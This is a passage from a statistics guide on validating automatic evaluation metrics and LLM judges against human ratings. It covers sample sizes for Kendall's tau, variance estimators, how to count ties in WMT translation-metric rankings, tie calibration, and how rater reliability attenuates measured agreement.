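An interval of the planned width may still contain the acceptance threshold. If the aim is to show that the metric exceeds it, power is the better basis for planning. Let $\tau_0$ be the threshold, $\tau_1$ the metric's true tau, and $\sigma = \sqrt{0.437/(n-4)}$ the standard deviation on the artanh scale. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, the metric passes if its sample value lies more than 1.645σ above $\operatorname{artanh}\tau_0$. For this to happen in 80% of studies, $\operatorname{artanh}\tau_1$ must lie a further 0.842σ above that line. The two distances add up to 2.487σ, and solving for *n* gives

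$$n = 4 + 0.437\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\operatorname{artanh}\tau_1 - \operatorname{artanh}\tau_0}\right)^2$$

For 90% power, 1.282 replaces 0.842. The table rounds every answer up.

| Threshold | True tau | Items, 80% power | Items, 90% power | Sample tau needed to pass (at 80% size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 273 | 376 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 70 | 96 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 33 | 44 | 0.20 |
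| 0 | 0.5 | 13 | 17 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 571 | 789 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 135 | 185 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 57 | 78 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 31 | 42 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 13 | 17 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 247 | 340 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 55 | 74 | 0.77 |

The number of items needed depends on the gap between the true tau and the threshold. About ten items are enough to show that a metric with a true tau of 0.6 is better than chance, but showing that its tau exceeds 0.5 takes 135. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of items, so showing that a true tau of 0.55 exceeds 0.5 takes about 570.

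Overestimating the true tau can also leave a study with too little power. Suppose the builders expect a tau of 0.7, set the threshold at 0.5 and rank 31 responses. If the true tau is 0.6, the metric is good enough, but they have only a 30% chance of showing that it is.

Often *n* is fixed because only so many models exist. The formula then gives the smallest true tau that the study could reliably distinguish from the threshold. With 20 models and a threshold of 0.5, that tau is 0.74. The metric would have to misorder no more than 13% of pairs for the study to have 80% power to show that it misorders fewer than 25%.

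Researchers in other fields also use this formula to plan sample sizes. *Beyond Expected Patterns in Insulin Needs of People With Type 1 Diabetes*, a study with nine participants, uses the two-sided version to estimate how many people it would have needed. This version replaces 1.645 with 1.96, which raises the number of items needed for a true tau of 0.3 from 33 to 40.

Some published tables give different figures. MRC CBU's *Table of sample sizes required for tests*, from a brain research unit in Cambridge, lists 106 items for detecting a Kendall correlation of 0.3 with 90% power in a one-sided test, while the formula gives 44. They differ probably because the table's "correlation" is the Pearson correlation of the underlying scores. A Pearson correlation of 0.3 between normal scores corresponds to a tau of 0.19, for which the formula gives 101 items. Checking which coefficient a table's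 first column lists helps avoid this mismatch.

### Why 190 pairs are not 190 observations

The number of pairs overstates the effective sample size for Kendall's tau, because each item appears in many pairs. Twenty items make 190 pairs and 100 items make 4,950, but if the metric overrates response A, it will probably get the pairs AB, AC and AD wrong together.

Statisticians call an average over all the pairs in a sample a U-statistic, and the theory of U-statistics shows how much the overlap matters. Score each pair +1 if it is concordant and −1 if it is discordant, so that tau is the average score. Now take one item and average its scores against every other item that the study might have drawn. Call the result $a$, the item's own agreement. Some items have a high $a$ because the metric places them well, and others a low one. For independent items without ties, the variance of the sample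 tau is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\tau) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\left[1 - \tau^2 + 2(n-2)\operatorname{Var}(a)\right]$$

If the pairs were independent, only $1-\tau^2$ would remain in the brackets. The other term measures how unevenly agreement is spread over the items, and it usually dominates in long lists. Xu and colleagues use the same formula, with $\operatorname{Var}(a)$ worked out for normal scores. At a true tau of 0.5, their version implies that the 190 pairs from 20 items estimate tau about as precisely as 50 independent pairs would, and the 4,950 pairs from 100 items about as precisely as 305.

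Since $\operatorname{Var}(a)$ can be estimated from the sample, an interval need not rely on the constant 0.437. Kiriliouk, Segers and Tsukahara (2019), in *Resampling Procedures with Empirical Beta Copulas*, in effect estimate $\operatorname{Var}(a)$ by

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{C_i}{n-1} - \hat\tau\right)^2$$

where $C_i$ is the number of concordant pairs that contain item *i* minus the number of discordant ones. They then put this estimate and the sample tau into the variance formula above. In their simulation with 40 items and unrelated scores, intervals with a nominal level of 95% covered the true value in 95.2% of 1,000 samples. Their average width was 0.449.

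Two hypothetical metrics, each ranking 20 responses, show what the estimator adds. The first reverses the order within each block of five neighbours, so its errors are small but spread across the whole ranking. The second ranks the responses correctly except for swapping the best and the worst. The intervals in the fifth column use the estimated standard error on the artanh scale.

| Metric | Discordant pairs | Tau | Standard error | 95% interval from the estimator | Bonett and Wright's interval |
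|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses blocks of five | 40 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.45 to 0.68 | 0.32 to 0.76 |
| Swaps best and worst | 37 | 0.61 | 0.24 | −0.04 to 0.90 | 0.37 to 0.78 |

The two taus are almost equal, but the second is much less certain because it depends on two responses, and another sample of 20 might contain none like them, or four. A language model judge could produce this pattern if it usually ranked answers well but gave top marks to an occasional fluent and dangerous one. Bonett and Wright's formula uses only tau and *n*, so it gives both metrics nearly the same interval. With 20 items the estimated intervals are rough too, but the difference between them is a good reason to examine each $C_i$. The responses with the lowest values are the ones the metric misplaces most badly.

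### When the planning formulas go wrong

The formulas assume that the items are drawn independently from the population of interest. Six models from two developers violate this assumption if each developer's models share training data and style. Many responses to the same few scenarios also violate it. Such clustering usually makes the effective sample size smaller than *n*, and resampling methods can account for it only if there are enough clusters.

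They also assume continuous scores, so ties do not occur. Human ratings on a five-point scale violate this assumption, as do judges that give the same few round scores.

The normality requirement is weaker than it sounds because tau depends only on order. The scores may have any shape, as long as some rescaling of each set would make the two jointly normal. Bonett and Wright count this as an advantage over Pearson's coefficient, whose intervals can fail badly when the scores have heavy tails. But rescaling cannot make every pair of score sets jointly normal. In a Clayton distribution, which Kiriliouk and colleagues use in their simulations, two sets of scores agree more closely at the bottom than at the top. A judge that reliably identifies terrible answers but separates good ones poorly would produce something similar. At a true tau of 0.5 with 100 items, the actual standard error for this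 distribution is 0.055, while Bonett and Wright's formula gives 0.051. Their 95% interval would cover the true value about 93% of the time, which is a tolerable error for planning.

Errors concentrated in a few items, as in the second imaginary metric, make the estimate of tau less precise. For independent items without ties, the variance of tau is at most $2(1-\tau^2)/n$, whatever the distribution. At a tau of 0.5, this limit is about six times the variance implied by Bonett and Wright's formula, so planning for the worst case would require about six times as many items.

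Bonett and Wright limit their formula to taus below 0.8, and report an earlier finding that it works reasonably well for more than ten items. With 20 items and a true tau of 0.9, their formula gives a standard error of 0.031, but the exact value for normal scores is 0.040, so the resulting interval is too narrow. The formula cannot be used when the sample tau is exactly 1, because artanh 1 is infinite. A perfect match in a short list therefore needs an exact calculation, such as the one under the Mallows model for five responses.

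### Intervals and tests for discrete scores

Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2026), in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, object to using Bonett and Wright's formula to analyse data. They point out that such approximations were derived for normally distributed data and that in 2002 Borkowf showed them to be inaccurate. They derive large-sample intervals that remain valid when scores are discrete, as ratings and rubric totals are.

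Their estimator uses the same idea of an item's own agreement. With $h_i$ and $m_i$ as the human and metric scores of item *i*, it is equivalent to

$$\hat\sigma^2_\tau = \frac{4}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat a_i - \hat\tau)^2, \qquad \hat a_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\operatorname{sgn}(h_i - h_j)\operatorname{sgn}(m_i - m_j)$$

The function sgn is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero, so a tied pair adds nothing to the sum. The interval is $\hat\tau \pm z\hat\sigma_\tau/\sqrt n$. Pohle and colleagues recommend computing the interval on the artanh scale, where the standard error is $\hat\sigma_\tau/\big(\sqrt n(1-\hat\tau^2)\big)$, and then converting the limits back to the $\tau$ scale.

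They tested 90% intervals on 1,000 simulated samples for each setting. These are the shares of intervals that covered the true tau, on the artanh scale:

| Scores | Items | True tau 0 | True tau 0.4 | True tau 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 87.8% | 88.0% | 91.2% |
| Normal | 200 | 89.7% | 88.5% | 88.3% |
| Very heavy tails | 50 | 86.6% | 86.7% | 86.1% |
| Very heavy tails | 200 | 89.7% | 89.3% | 87.5% |

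With 1,000 samples, chance alone can move each coverage figure by about two percentage points. The intervals are therefore slightly too narrow at 50 items in the harder cases and nearly right at 200. Without the transformation, coverage for heavy-tailed scores with a true tau of 0.8 and 50 items drops to 83.7%. For discrete scores, Pohle and colleagues simulated intervals for gamma, a relative of tau that leaves out tied pairs. With Poisson counts and 50 items, the transformed intervals covered the true gamma in 87% to 89% of samples.

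All these simulations use at least 50 items, while most studies have fewer than 50 models. The estimator also leaves out the $1-\tau^2$ term, which has little effect in long lists but can have a large effect in short ones. For the hypothetical metric that reverses blocks of five, it would give a standard error of 0.013 instead of 0.059. With 20 models, the estimator of Kiriliouk and colleagues is safer.

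Ties also affect the test of whether metric and human scores are related at all. For large *n* without ties, the null variance of tau is close to $4/(9n)$. Pohle and colleagues show that with ties it becomes

$$\frac{4}{9n}\,(1 - t_h)(1 - t_m)$$

where $t_h$ is the probability that three randomly drawn responses all get the same human score, and $t_m$ is the same for the metric. Many programs report tau-b, a variant that rescales tau to allow for ties. Its null variance is the expression above divided by $(1-s_h)(1-s_m)$, where $s_h$ and $s_m$ are the probabilities that two responses tie.

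If the human raters and the metric both use a five-point scale and give each grade equally often, then *t* is 0.04 and *s* is 0.2 for each, and the null variance of tau-b is 1.44 times its value without ties. A researcher who ignores the ties and tests at the one-sided 5% level will accept about 8.5% of metrics whose scores are unrelated to the human ratings. If both give only "safe" or "unsafe" labels, split evenly, the false acceptance rate is about 14%.

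In the simulations, the corrected tests kept their false rejection rates close to the nominal level. With Poisson counts and a nominal level of 10%, the test based on tau-b wrongly rejected independence in 11.1% of samples of 50 and 9.6% of samples of 200. Dependence between observations was harder to correct for. In strongly autocorrelated series of normal scores, where each value resembles the one before, the test based on tau rejected a true null hypothesis 20% of the time with 50 observations and 14% with 800, even after correction for the dependence.

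Bonett and Wright's formula is still useful before a study, when there are no data from which to estimate $\operatorname{Var}(a)$. After the rankings are collected, an interval estimated from them is better. Pohle and colleagues note that R's basic correlation test gives a confidence interval only for Pearson's coefficient, and they have published a package that adds intervals for tau and related coefficients.

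## Counting ties in human and metric rankings

The planning formulas leave out ties, which are common in human ratings. In the 2022 translation data that Deutsch and colleagues analysed, experts scored both translations equally in 53% of the English–German pairs, 42% of the Chinese–English pairs and 44% of the English–Russian pairs. A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, so an analyst can drop it, count it against the metric, or credit a metric that also scores the two equally. In the same data, this choice moved one metric from first place to fifteenth.

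### What a tie can mean

Two responses may get the same score because they are equally good, and this was probably the reason for most ties in the 2022 data. In three quarters of the English–German tied pairs, the experts had found no errors in either translation.

Other ties come from the scale. The experts' score was a sum of penalties, usually 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, so one major error tied with five minor ones. Dividing the sum by the length of the translation cut the share of tied pairs for English–Russian from 44% to 37%. A metric's scale can create ties in the same way. In the error-marking task of WMT (2026), metrics mark the errors in a translation, and the organisers convert the marks to a score by subtracting 10 points from 100 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. A translation with one major error therefore scores 90, the same as one with four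 minor errors.

Averaging can also tie responses that no rater considered equal. Suppose two people rate the answers about the scarce medicine from 1 to 5. One answer gets 3 from both, while another gets 5 from a rater who finds it humane and 1 from a rater who finds it reckless. Both answers average 3, but only because the raters disagree about the second, so there is no reason to expect a metric to reproduce the tie. Moral benchmarks probably have many ties like this. Researchers can identify them only from the individual ratings, so a study should keep those ratings as well as the averages. Asking raters directly whether two responses are equally good helps to distinguish responses they consider equal from those tied only because the scale is coarse.

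### Tau-a, tau-b, gamma and the WMT variants

Every statistic in common use can be computed from five counts. *C* and *D* are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs. $T_h$ is the number of pairs tied only in the human ranking, $T_m$ the number tied only in the metric ranking, and $T_{hm}$ the number tied in both. They add up to the total number of pairs, *P*.

| Statistic | Formula | Years in use at WMT |
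|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | $(C-D)/P$ | none |
| Tau-b | $(C-D)/\sqrt{(C+D+T_h)(C+D+T_m)}$ | 2021–2022 |
| 2010 variant | $(C-D-T_m)/(C+D+T_m)$ | 2010–2012, 2017–2020 |
| 2013 variant, identical to Goodman and Kruskal's gamma | $(C-D)/(C+D)$ | 2013 |
| 2014 variant | $(C-D)/(C+D+T_m)$ | 2014–2016 |

The three WMT variants all exclude pairs that humans tied. They differ in how they treat pairs that humans ordered but the metric tied. The 2010 variant counts these pairs as errors, and gamma drops them. The 2014 variant equals the value gamma would have on average if a coin toss broke each of these ties.

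An example shows what ties cost. Suppose raters grade 20 responses as good, fair or poor, and the grades go to 12, 5 and 3 responses. The grades order 12 × 5 + 12 × 3 + 5 × 3 = 111 of the 190 pairs and leave 79 tied. Three metrics score the same responses:

- The fine metric gives 20 different scores and orders all 111 pairs correctly.
- The matching metric reproduces the three human grades exactly.
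- The one-alarm metric gives a low score to one of the poor responses and the same high score to the other 19.

| Statistic | Fine metric | Matching metric | One-alarm metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Tau-b | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 2010 variant | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.69 |
| Gamma | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2014 variant | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

The fine metric puts no pairs in the wrong order, yet it scores only 0.58 on tau-a and 0.76 on tau-b. Without ties, a tau of 0.58 would mean that 21% of pairs were in the wrong order. An acceptance threshold of 0.6 on tau-a would therefore reject every possible metric on these data. Gamma, by contrast, gives a perfect score even to the one-alarm metric, which separates only 17 of the 111 pairs.

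### The null variance with ties

The null variance that Pohle and colleagues derive for tied scores holds for large samples. An exact formula covers small ones. Let *g* be the size of each group of tied responses, and for the human scores let

$$v_h=\sum g(g-1)(2g+5),\quad a_h=\sum g(g-1)(g-2),\quad b_h=\sum g(g-1)$$

with $v_m$, $a_m$ and $b_m$ defined in the same way for the metric. The variance of $C-D$ for a worthless metric is then

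$$\operatorname{Var}_0(C-D)=\frac{n(n-1)(2n+5)-v_h-v_m}{18}+\frac{a_h a_m}{9n(n-1)(n-2)}+\frac{b_h b_m}{2n(n-1)}$$

To test any of the coefficients except the 2010 variant, a researcher can divide $C-D$ by the square root of this variance.

For the 20 graded responses, the standard deviation of $C-D$ is 30.8 without ties, 26.8 if only the human grades are tied, and 23.4 if the metric also ties responses in groups of 12, 5 and 3. Ties reduce tau-b's divisor proportionally more, so the standard deviation of tau-b rises from 0.162 to 0.184 and 0.211, respectively. A one-sided 5% test that used the tie-free 0.162 would accept about 7% of metrics unrelated to the human grades if only the human grades were tied, and about 10% if both were.

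In very short lists, ties can make a significant result impossible. Suppose raters label three of five responses safe and two unsafe. A metric that ranks at random puts all the safe responses above the unsafe ones one time in ten, so even a perfect ranking has a P value of 0.10.

### How ties changed the ranking of translation metrics

Modern metrics differ greatly in how often they tie. Metric-X, a model trained to predict human ratings, tied 0.7% of the English–German pairs. GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts GPT-4 for a quality score, tied 69.6%, and MaTESe, which marks errors and adds up penalties, tied 71.9%. A language model that judges moral responses will probably tie often, as GEMBA-GPT-4 does.

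Deutsch and colleagues use six items to show why the older statistics cannot compare such metrics fairly. The human scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, swapping only the last two. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which orders the last two correctly but misses all six tied pairs.

| | Tau-a | Tau-b | Gamma, 2010 and 2014 variants | Pairs right, counting ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
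| Swaps the last two | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 14 of 15 |
| Misses every tie | 0.60 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 9 of 15 |

Tau-b gives the two metrics almost the same score, and all the other statistics give a higher score to the one with more mistakes. Gamma and the 2010 and 2014 variants give that metric the same score as a perfect one.

Averaging tau-b over scenarios creates another problem. If a metric gives every response to a scenario the same score, the denominator is zero and tau-b is undefined. WMT left such cases out of the average, so a metric's average could rise if it tied responses that were hard to order. Deutsch and colleagues tested this by sorting Metric-X's scores into a few equal-width buckets, which raised its average tau-b by a large margin because the hard passages were excluded.

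The same effect had already distorted the real 2022 ranking. MaTESe had a tau-b of 0.281 and Metric-X 0.270, but MaTESe's average covered 773 passages and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On those 773 passages, Metric-X scored 0.296. Replacing undefined values with zero would unfairly penalise a metric for tying responses that the humans also tied.

The table shows English–German results, with each metric's rank among 18 in brackets. The last two columns give the share of pairs each metric gets right, counting correctly predicted ties. "Constant" is a hypothetical metric that scores every pair as a tie.

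| Metric | Tau-b | 2010 variant | Accuracy with ties | Accuracy after tie calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 0.322 (1) | −0.367 (15) | 0.567 (3) | 0.573 (6) |
| MaTESe | 0.281 (2) | −0.459 (16) | 0.582 (1) | 0.582 (4) |
| Metric-X | 0.270 (4) | 0.381 (1) | 0.325 (11) | 0.605 (1) |
| COMET-22 | 0.258 (5) | 0.366 (2) | 0.325 (12) | 0.594 (3) |
| Constant | 0.000 (17) | −1.000 (18) | 0.534 (4) | 0.534 (18) |

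GEMBA-GPT-4 ranks first, fifteenth, third or sixth depending on the column, though its scores are the same in all of them. Under the 2010 variant, a tie can only lower a metric's result. Breaking MaTESe's ties at random would have raised its result from −0.459 to about 0.15 without adding any information about the translations.

### Pairwise accuracy with ties

Deutsch and colleagues propose to replace tau with the share of pairs that the metric either orders correctly or correctly calls tied:

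$$\text{accuracy with ties} = \frac{C+T_{hm}}{C+D+T_h+T_m+T_{hm}}$$

It is defined for every scenario, so the average includes all of them. In the example with 20 graded responses, the fine metric scores 0.58, the matching metric 1.00 and the one-alarm metric 0.49.

A low accuracy is harder to interpret than a low tau, because chance agreement depends on how often humans tie. On English–German, the constant metric, which ties every pair, scored 0.534 because experts tied about 53% of pairs. The best metric, Metric-X, scored 0.605, which is only 15% of the distance from the constant metric's score to a perfect one. On English–Russian, the constant metric scored 0.444 and Metric-X 0.606, which is 29% of the distance. Metric-X therefore did much better on English–Russian, even though its two accuracies are almost identical.

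Reporting accuracy separately for pairs that humans tied and pairs that they ordered also helps. The share of human ties that the metric also ties is $T_{hm}/(T_{hm}+T_h)$, and the share of human-ordered pairs that it orders correctly is $C/(C+D+T_m)$. The constant metric scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. COMET-22 was better at finding ties than at ordering the remaining pairs, which cannot be seen from its overall accuracy.

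### Tie calibration

Counting ties puts metrics with finely graded scores at a disadvantage. Metric-X almost never gives two translations exactly the same score, so before any adjustment it ranked eleventh, below the constant metric. Tie calibration corrects this by choosing a threshold and counting two metric scores as tied when they differ by less than that threshold.

In one example, humans grade responses A and B as good, C and D as fair, and E as poor. The metric scores them 88, 86, 74, 71 and 78, so it overrates E. Calibration starts with a threshold of zero, where the metric has no ties and gets six of the ten pairs right. It then goes through the pairs from the smallest score difference to the largest, ties each one in turn, and recounts the correct pairs.

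| Threshold | Pair that becomes tied | Effect | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | | 6 |
| 2 | A and B | humans tied them, so the metric gains a pair | 7 |
| 3 | C and D | humans tied them, so the metric gains a pair | 8 |
| 4 | C and E | wrong order before, wrong tie now | 8 |
| 7 | D and E | wrong order before, wrong tie now | 8 |
| 8 | B and E | right order before, wrong tie now | 7 |

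Further ties only reduce the count, which falls to two when all ten pairs are tied. Calibration therefore selects a threshold of 3, which gives an accuracy of 0.8. With many scenarios, calibration compares only responses to the same scenario but uses one threshold for all scenarios.

Raising the threshold makes the metric tie more pairs. Accuracy rises if more of these new ties are pairs that humans also tied than pairs the metric had ranked as humans did, and falls if fewer are. Pairs the metric had ranked in the opposite order to humans are wrong either way. The best threshold therefore depends on how often humans tie, and may not suit data with a different tie rate. Deutsch and colleagues tested this with the metric BLEURT-20 on the 2021 and 2022 data. For English–German, the best threshold changed by 0.03, and using the other year's threshold changed accuracy by about 2% of its value.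 For Chinese–English, the thresholds did not transfer between years. Humans had tied 23% of those pairs in 2021 and 41% in 2022, and predicting a tie almost never improved accuracy in 2021.

The procedure also assumes that a given score difference means the same everywhere on the scale, although Metric-X's new ties fell mostly among high-scoring translations. It does not produce a ranking, because ties do not carry over from one pair to another. In the example, at a threshold of 4, C ties with both D and E, but D and E are not tied with each other. The procedure should not be combined with gamma, because turning a discordant pair into a tie would remove the error from the count.

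### Objections to calibrated accuracy

Perrella and colleagues, who introduced sentinel metrics in 2024, objected that WMT's procedure favours metrics with continuous scores. Calibration can choose from many thresholds for such a metric, but from only a few for a metric with a few round scores. In the English–German data, calibration raised Metric-X from 0.325 to 0.605 and left MaTESe at 0.582. The threshold also contains information about how often humans tied in the test data.

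Deutsch and colleagues defended calibration on the test data as a fair way to compare metrics when thresholds don't carry over from year to year. They cited a precedent in speech translation, where evaluators choose the best sentence boundaries on the test set. They also found that the threshold search is stable, since using only 10% of the pairs changed the final accuracy by less than 0.0001. These arguments are reasonable for ranking metrics against each other on more than 100,000 pairs, but they don't establish how accurate a metric would be on new data with a threshold fixed beforehand, which benchmark builders usually need to know.

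Sentinels also revealed a weakness in the accuracy itself. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, which Deutsch co-wrote, reports results for 26 metrics on English–German translations from 2024. A sentinel given only the translation ranked sixth with an accuracy of 0.517, ahead of COMET-22 at 0.482. Sentinels that gave every translation of a passage the same score reached 0.429, nearly matching BLEU's 0.431. In the 2023 English–German data, second and third rounds of human ratings ranked only fifth and eighth when evaluated as metrics.

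The paper attributes the problem to the equal weight that accuracy, like tau, gives to every pair, which means many small errors of style can outweigh a few serious errors of meaning. The paper tests this with ideal detectors that each find every error of one type and nothing else. The detectors' accuracy correlated at 0.66 with how common the error type was, but only at 0.30 with how heavily experts penalised a single error of that type.

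The proposed alternative computes Pearson's coefficient between the differences in human scores and the differences in metric scores for all pairs of translations of the same passage. Its correlations were 0.40 with frequency and 0.74 with severity. It ranked the sentinel sixteenth and the two rounds of human ratings first and second. However, like Pearson's coefficient, it is sensitive to outliers.

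The severity of ranking errors also matters for a safety benchmark. A judge loses very little accuracy if it orders hundreds of harmless answers well but ranks a dangerous answer above a mediocre one. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs that humans scored far apart would show this failure.

### Calibrating on a small sample

Choosing a tie threshold on a few dozen responses and reporting accuracy on the same responses overstates how good the metric is. For example, humans might tie responses A and B and place both above C, while a worthless metric scores all three uniformly at random. With any threshold fixed beforehand, this metric gets one pair in three right on average. Picking the best threshold after seeing the scores raises the average to one pair in two, entirely by fitting chance.

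The excess shrinks as the number of pairs grows, but it can still matter in a typical validation study. Five responses to each of six scenarios give 60 pairs within scenarios. A threshold that happens to classify three extra pairs correctly raises accuracy by five percentage points. In the English–German data, the best metric beat the constant one by only seven points.

The builders can avoid the problem with held-out data, choosing the threshold on one set of scenarios and measuring accuracy on another. If they have too few ratings for that, they can use cross-validation. They leave out one scenario at a time, choose the threshold on the rest, score the omitted scenario, and average the results. All responses to a scenario should stay in the same set, since a difficult scenario affects every response to it. If the threshold changes a lot from one round to the next, the sample is too small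 to determine it.

It also helps to know how wide a range of thresholds works well. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) tuned a language model judge to separate error-free translations from the rest, using about 70% of their older data and keeping 30% for testing. Because the new human ratings would follow a different procedure, they preferred a judge whose results stayed nearly constant over a wide range of thresholds, even if its peak result was slightly lower. In the example with five responses, the accuracy is 0.8 for any threshold from 3 up to just below 8, so a threshold near the middle of that range would be safer for new data than 3.

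### Response-level practice at WMT in 2025 and 2026

Lavie and colleagues used accuracy with tie calibration for the response-level ranking in 2025, as WMT had done in 2024, and included two sentinels among the baselines. They then grouped the metrics by significance, starting from the highest score. Each metric joined the current group unless it differed significantly, at the 5% level, from a metric already in that group. Two metrics can therefore end up in different groups even if they don't differ significantly from each other.

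The source-only sentinel gives all translations of a passage the same score, so it is correct only when humans also tied them. Its average accuracy of 0.193 over the 14 language pairs with reference translations therefore implies that humans tied about 19% of translation pairs, far below the 53% in the 2022 English–German data. Most raters in 2025 used a scale from 0 to 100 instead of counting errors, and they saw only the half of the passages whose translations differed most.

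With so few human ties, coarse scores hurt a metric more, because tie calibration can create ties but not break them. This may help explain why language models did badly at the response level that year. GPT-4.1 scored slightly below the sentinel that saw only the translation, which reached 0.494. Lavie and colleagues mention other possible causes, including harder and longer passages and a wider range of languages.

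The 2026 task of labelling passages as error-free or not aims to find translations that people can use without checking. WMT (2026) counts a passage as error-free if its human score is at least 85 and the rater marked no errors. The organisers warn that 85 suits their own rating procedure and may not suit scores from elsewhere. Teams in the WMT (2026) score-prediction task supply their own threshold and state whether a score exactly on it passes, which matters when a judge gives many passages exactly 85 or 90.

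The task ranks metrics by the Matthews correlation coefficient, because one label is likely to be much more common than the other. Let *TP* and *TN* be the passages that the metric correctly labels error-free and faulty, and *FP* and *FN* those it wrongly labels error-free and faulty:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\times TN-FP\times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Suppose 20 of 100 passages are error-free. A metric that labels every passage faulty is right 80% of the time. A second metric that correctly passes 12 of the 20, but also passes eight faulty ones, is right 84% of the time, so it looks only slightly better by accuracy. Its Matthews correlation coefficient is 0.5, while the first metric's is 0 by convention because the formula gives zero divided by zero.

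When both sides use only two labels, the coefficient equals tau-b computed over all pairs of passages. A safety benchmark that compares "safe" and "unsafe" labels from people and a judge can therefore report the same number under either name.

### Choosing a statistic and reporting ties

How to count ties depends on what the human ties mean and what the metric is for, so the builders should decide before they see the metric's results.

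| Situation | Statistic |
|---|---|
| Human and metric ties are both rare | Tau-a or tau-b, which will be nearly equal |
| Human ties come mainly from a coarse scale | 2014 variant, which ignores them and gives the metric no credit for its own ties |
| Human ties mean equal quality, and the metric should recognise it | Accuracy with ties, with a threshold from held-out data |
| Human ties come from averaging over raters who disagree | Accuracy with ties against each rater separately, then averaged |
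| The metric will filter single responses | Matthews coefficient, with precision and recall |

If one rater prefers A and the other prefers B, a metric that orders the pair either way gets half the credit when it is compared with each rater separately. It would get none if it were compared with their averaged scores.

Gamma is unsuitable as the main result for a metric with many ties. Tau-b is acceptable for a single list, but a study that averages it over scenarios should report how many scenarios had an undefined tau-b and compare metrics only on scenarios where tau-b is defined for all of them.

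The five pair counts for each scenario are the most useful data to publish, since readers can compute every statistic in this family from them. Researchers should also describe the rating scale and report whether they averaged ratings across raters before counting ties, along with the accuracy of a metric that scores every pair as tied. If they used tie calibration, readers also need the threshold and the data used to set it.

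## How many raters each response needs

The sample-size formulas treat the human ranking as fixed, but it comes from a few raters, and other raters would have produced a somewhat different one. This noise makes a good metric look worse than it is. Adding raters per response reduces the noise but leaves less money for rating more responses.

### Rater reliability

If every suitable person rated a response, the average would be its true score, in the statistical sense. A single rater's score is the true score plus an error. Rater reliability is the share of variation in human scores that comes from the responses and not from the raters:

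$$\rho_1=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

Here $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the true scores and $\sigma_E^2$ the variance of one rater's errors. If these are 40 and 60, the reliability of a single rater is 0.4. Averaging three raters with independent errors cuts the error variance to 20, so the reliability rises to 40/60, or 0.67. The general rule for *K* raters is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, uses to show how longer tests become more reliable:

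$$\rho_K=\frac{K\rho_1}{1+(K-1)\rho_1}$$

The average score from five such raters has a reliability of 0.77, and the average from ten has 0.87. The average correlation between pairs of raters who scored the same responses is a simple estimate of $\rho_1$. Like tau, this correlation rises if the sample includes a few responses that everyone recognises as terrible.

A strict rater who takes ten points off every response doesn't change the ranking as long as all raters score all responses. If different people score different responses, a response can rank low merely because its rater was strict, so strictness becomes another source of error.

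Averaging reduces only errors that differ between raters. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that two judges can agree closely because they share a bias. If most people give long answers too much credit, averaging a hundred ratings will produce a reliable score that is still too high for long answers.

### How rating noise lowers tau

Let *r* be the metric's Pearson correlation with the true scores. Its correlation with the average of *K* raters is only $r\sqrt{\rho_K}$, an effect called attenuation. For jointly normal scores, the earlier formula for the true tau then gives an average measured tau of

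$$\tau_{\text{measured}}=\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\left(r\sqrt{\rho_K}\right)$$

The table uses a single-rater reliability of 0.4. The good metric has a true *r* of 0.8, which corresponds to a tau of 0.59, and the perfect metric reproduces the true scores exactly.

| Raters | Reliability | Measured tau, good metric | Measured tau, perfect metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
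| 5 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

An acceptance threshold of 0.5 would usually reject the good metric in a study with three raters, and even the perfect metric in a study with one. Builders therefore need to decide whether their threshold applies to agreement with the true scores or with the average of a particular number of raters. A tau of 0.5 with the true scores corresponds to 0.39 with the average of three raters.

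The formula can also recover the true tau from the measured one. With three raters, a measured tau of 0.45 corrects to the true 0.59, provided the reliability estimate is right. If the single-rater reliability were 0.3, the corrected tau would be 0.67, and if it were 0.5, 0.54. A small study cannot estimate reliability much more precisely than that range, so it should report both the measured and corrected tau.

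The correction for attenuation assumes that the raters' errors are uncorrelated with the metric's. If people and a language model judge both reward a confident tone, the measured tau may be higher than the true one, and the correction will raise it further.

### Why a metric can beat a human rater

Agreement between people is a useful reference point for a metric, but not the upper limit that researchers often take it to be. With a reliability of 0.4, two raters agree with each other at a tau of about 0.26, and one rater agrees with the average of three others at about 0.35. The good metric in the table reaches 0.45 with the average of three raters, about 0.10 higher than a typical rater.

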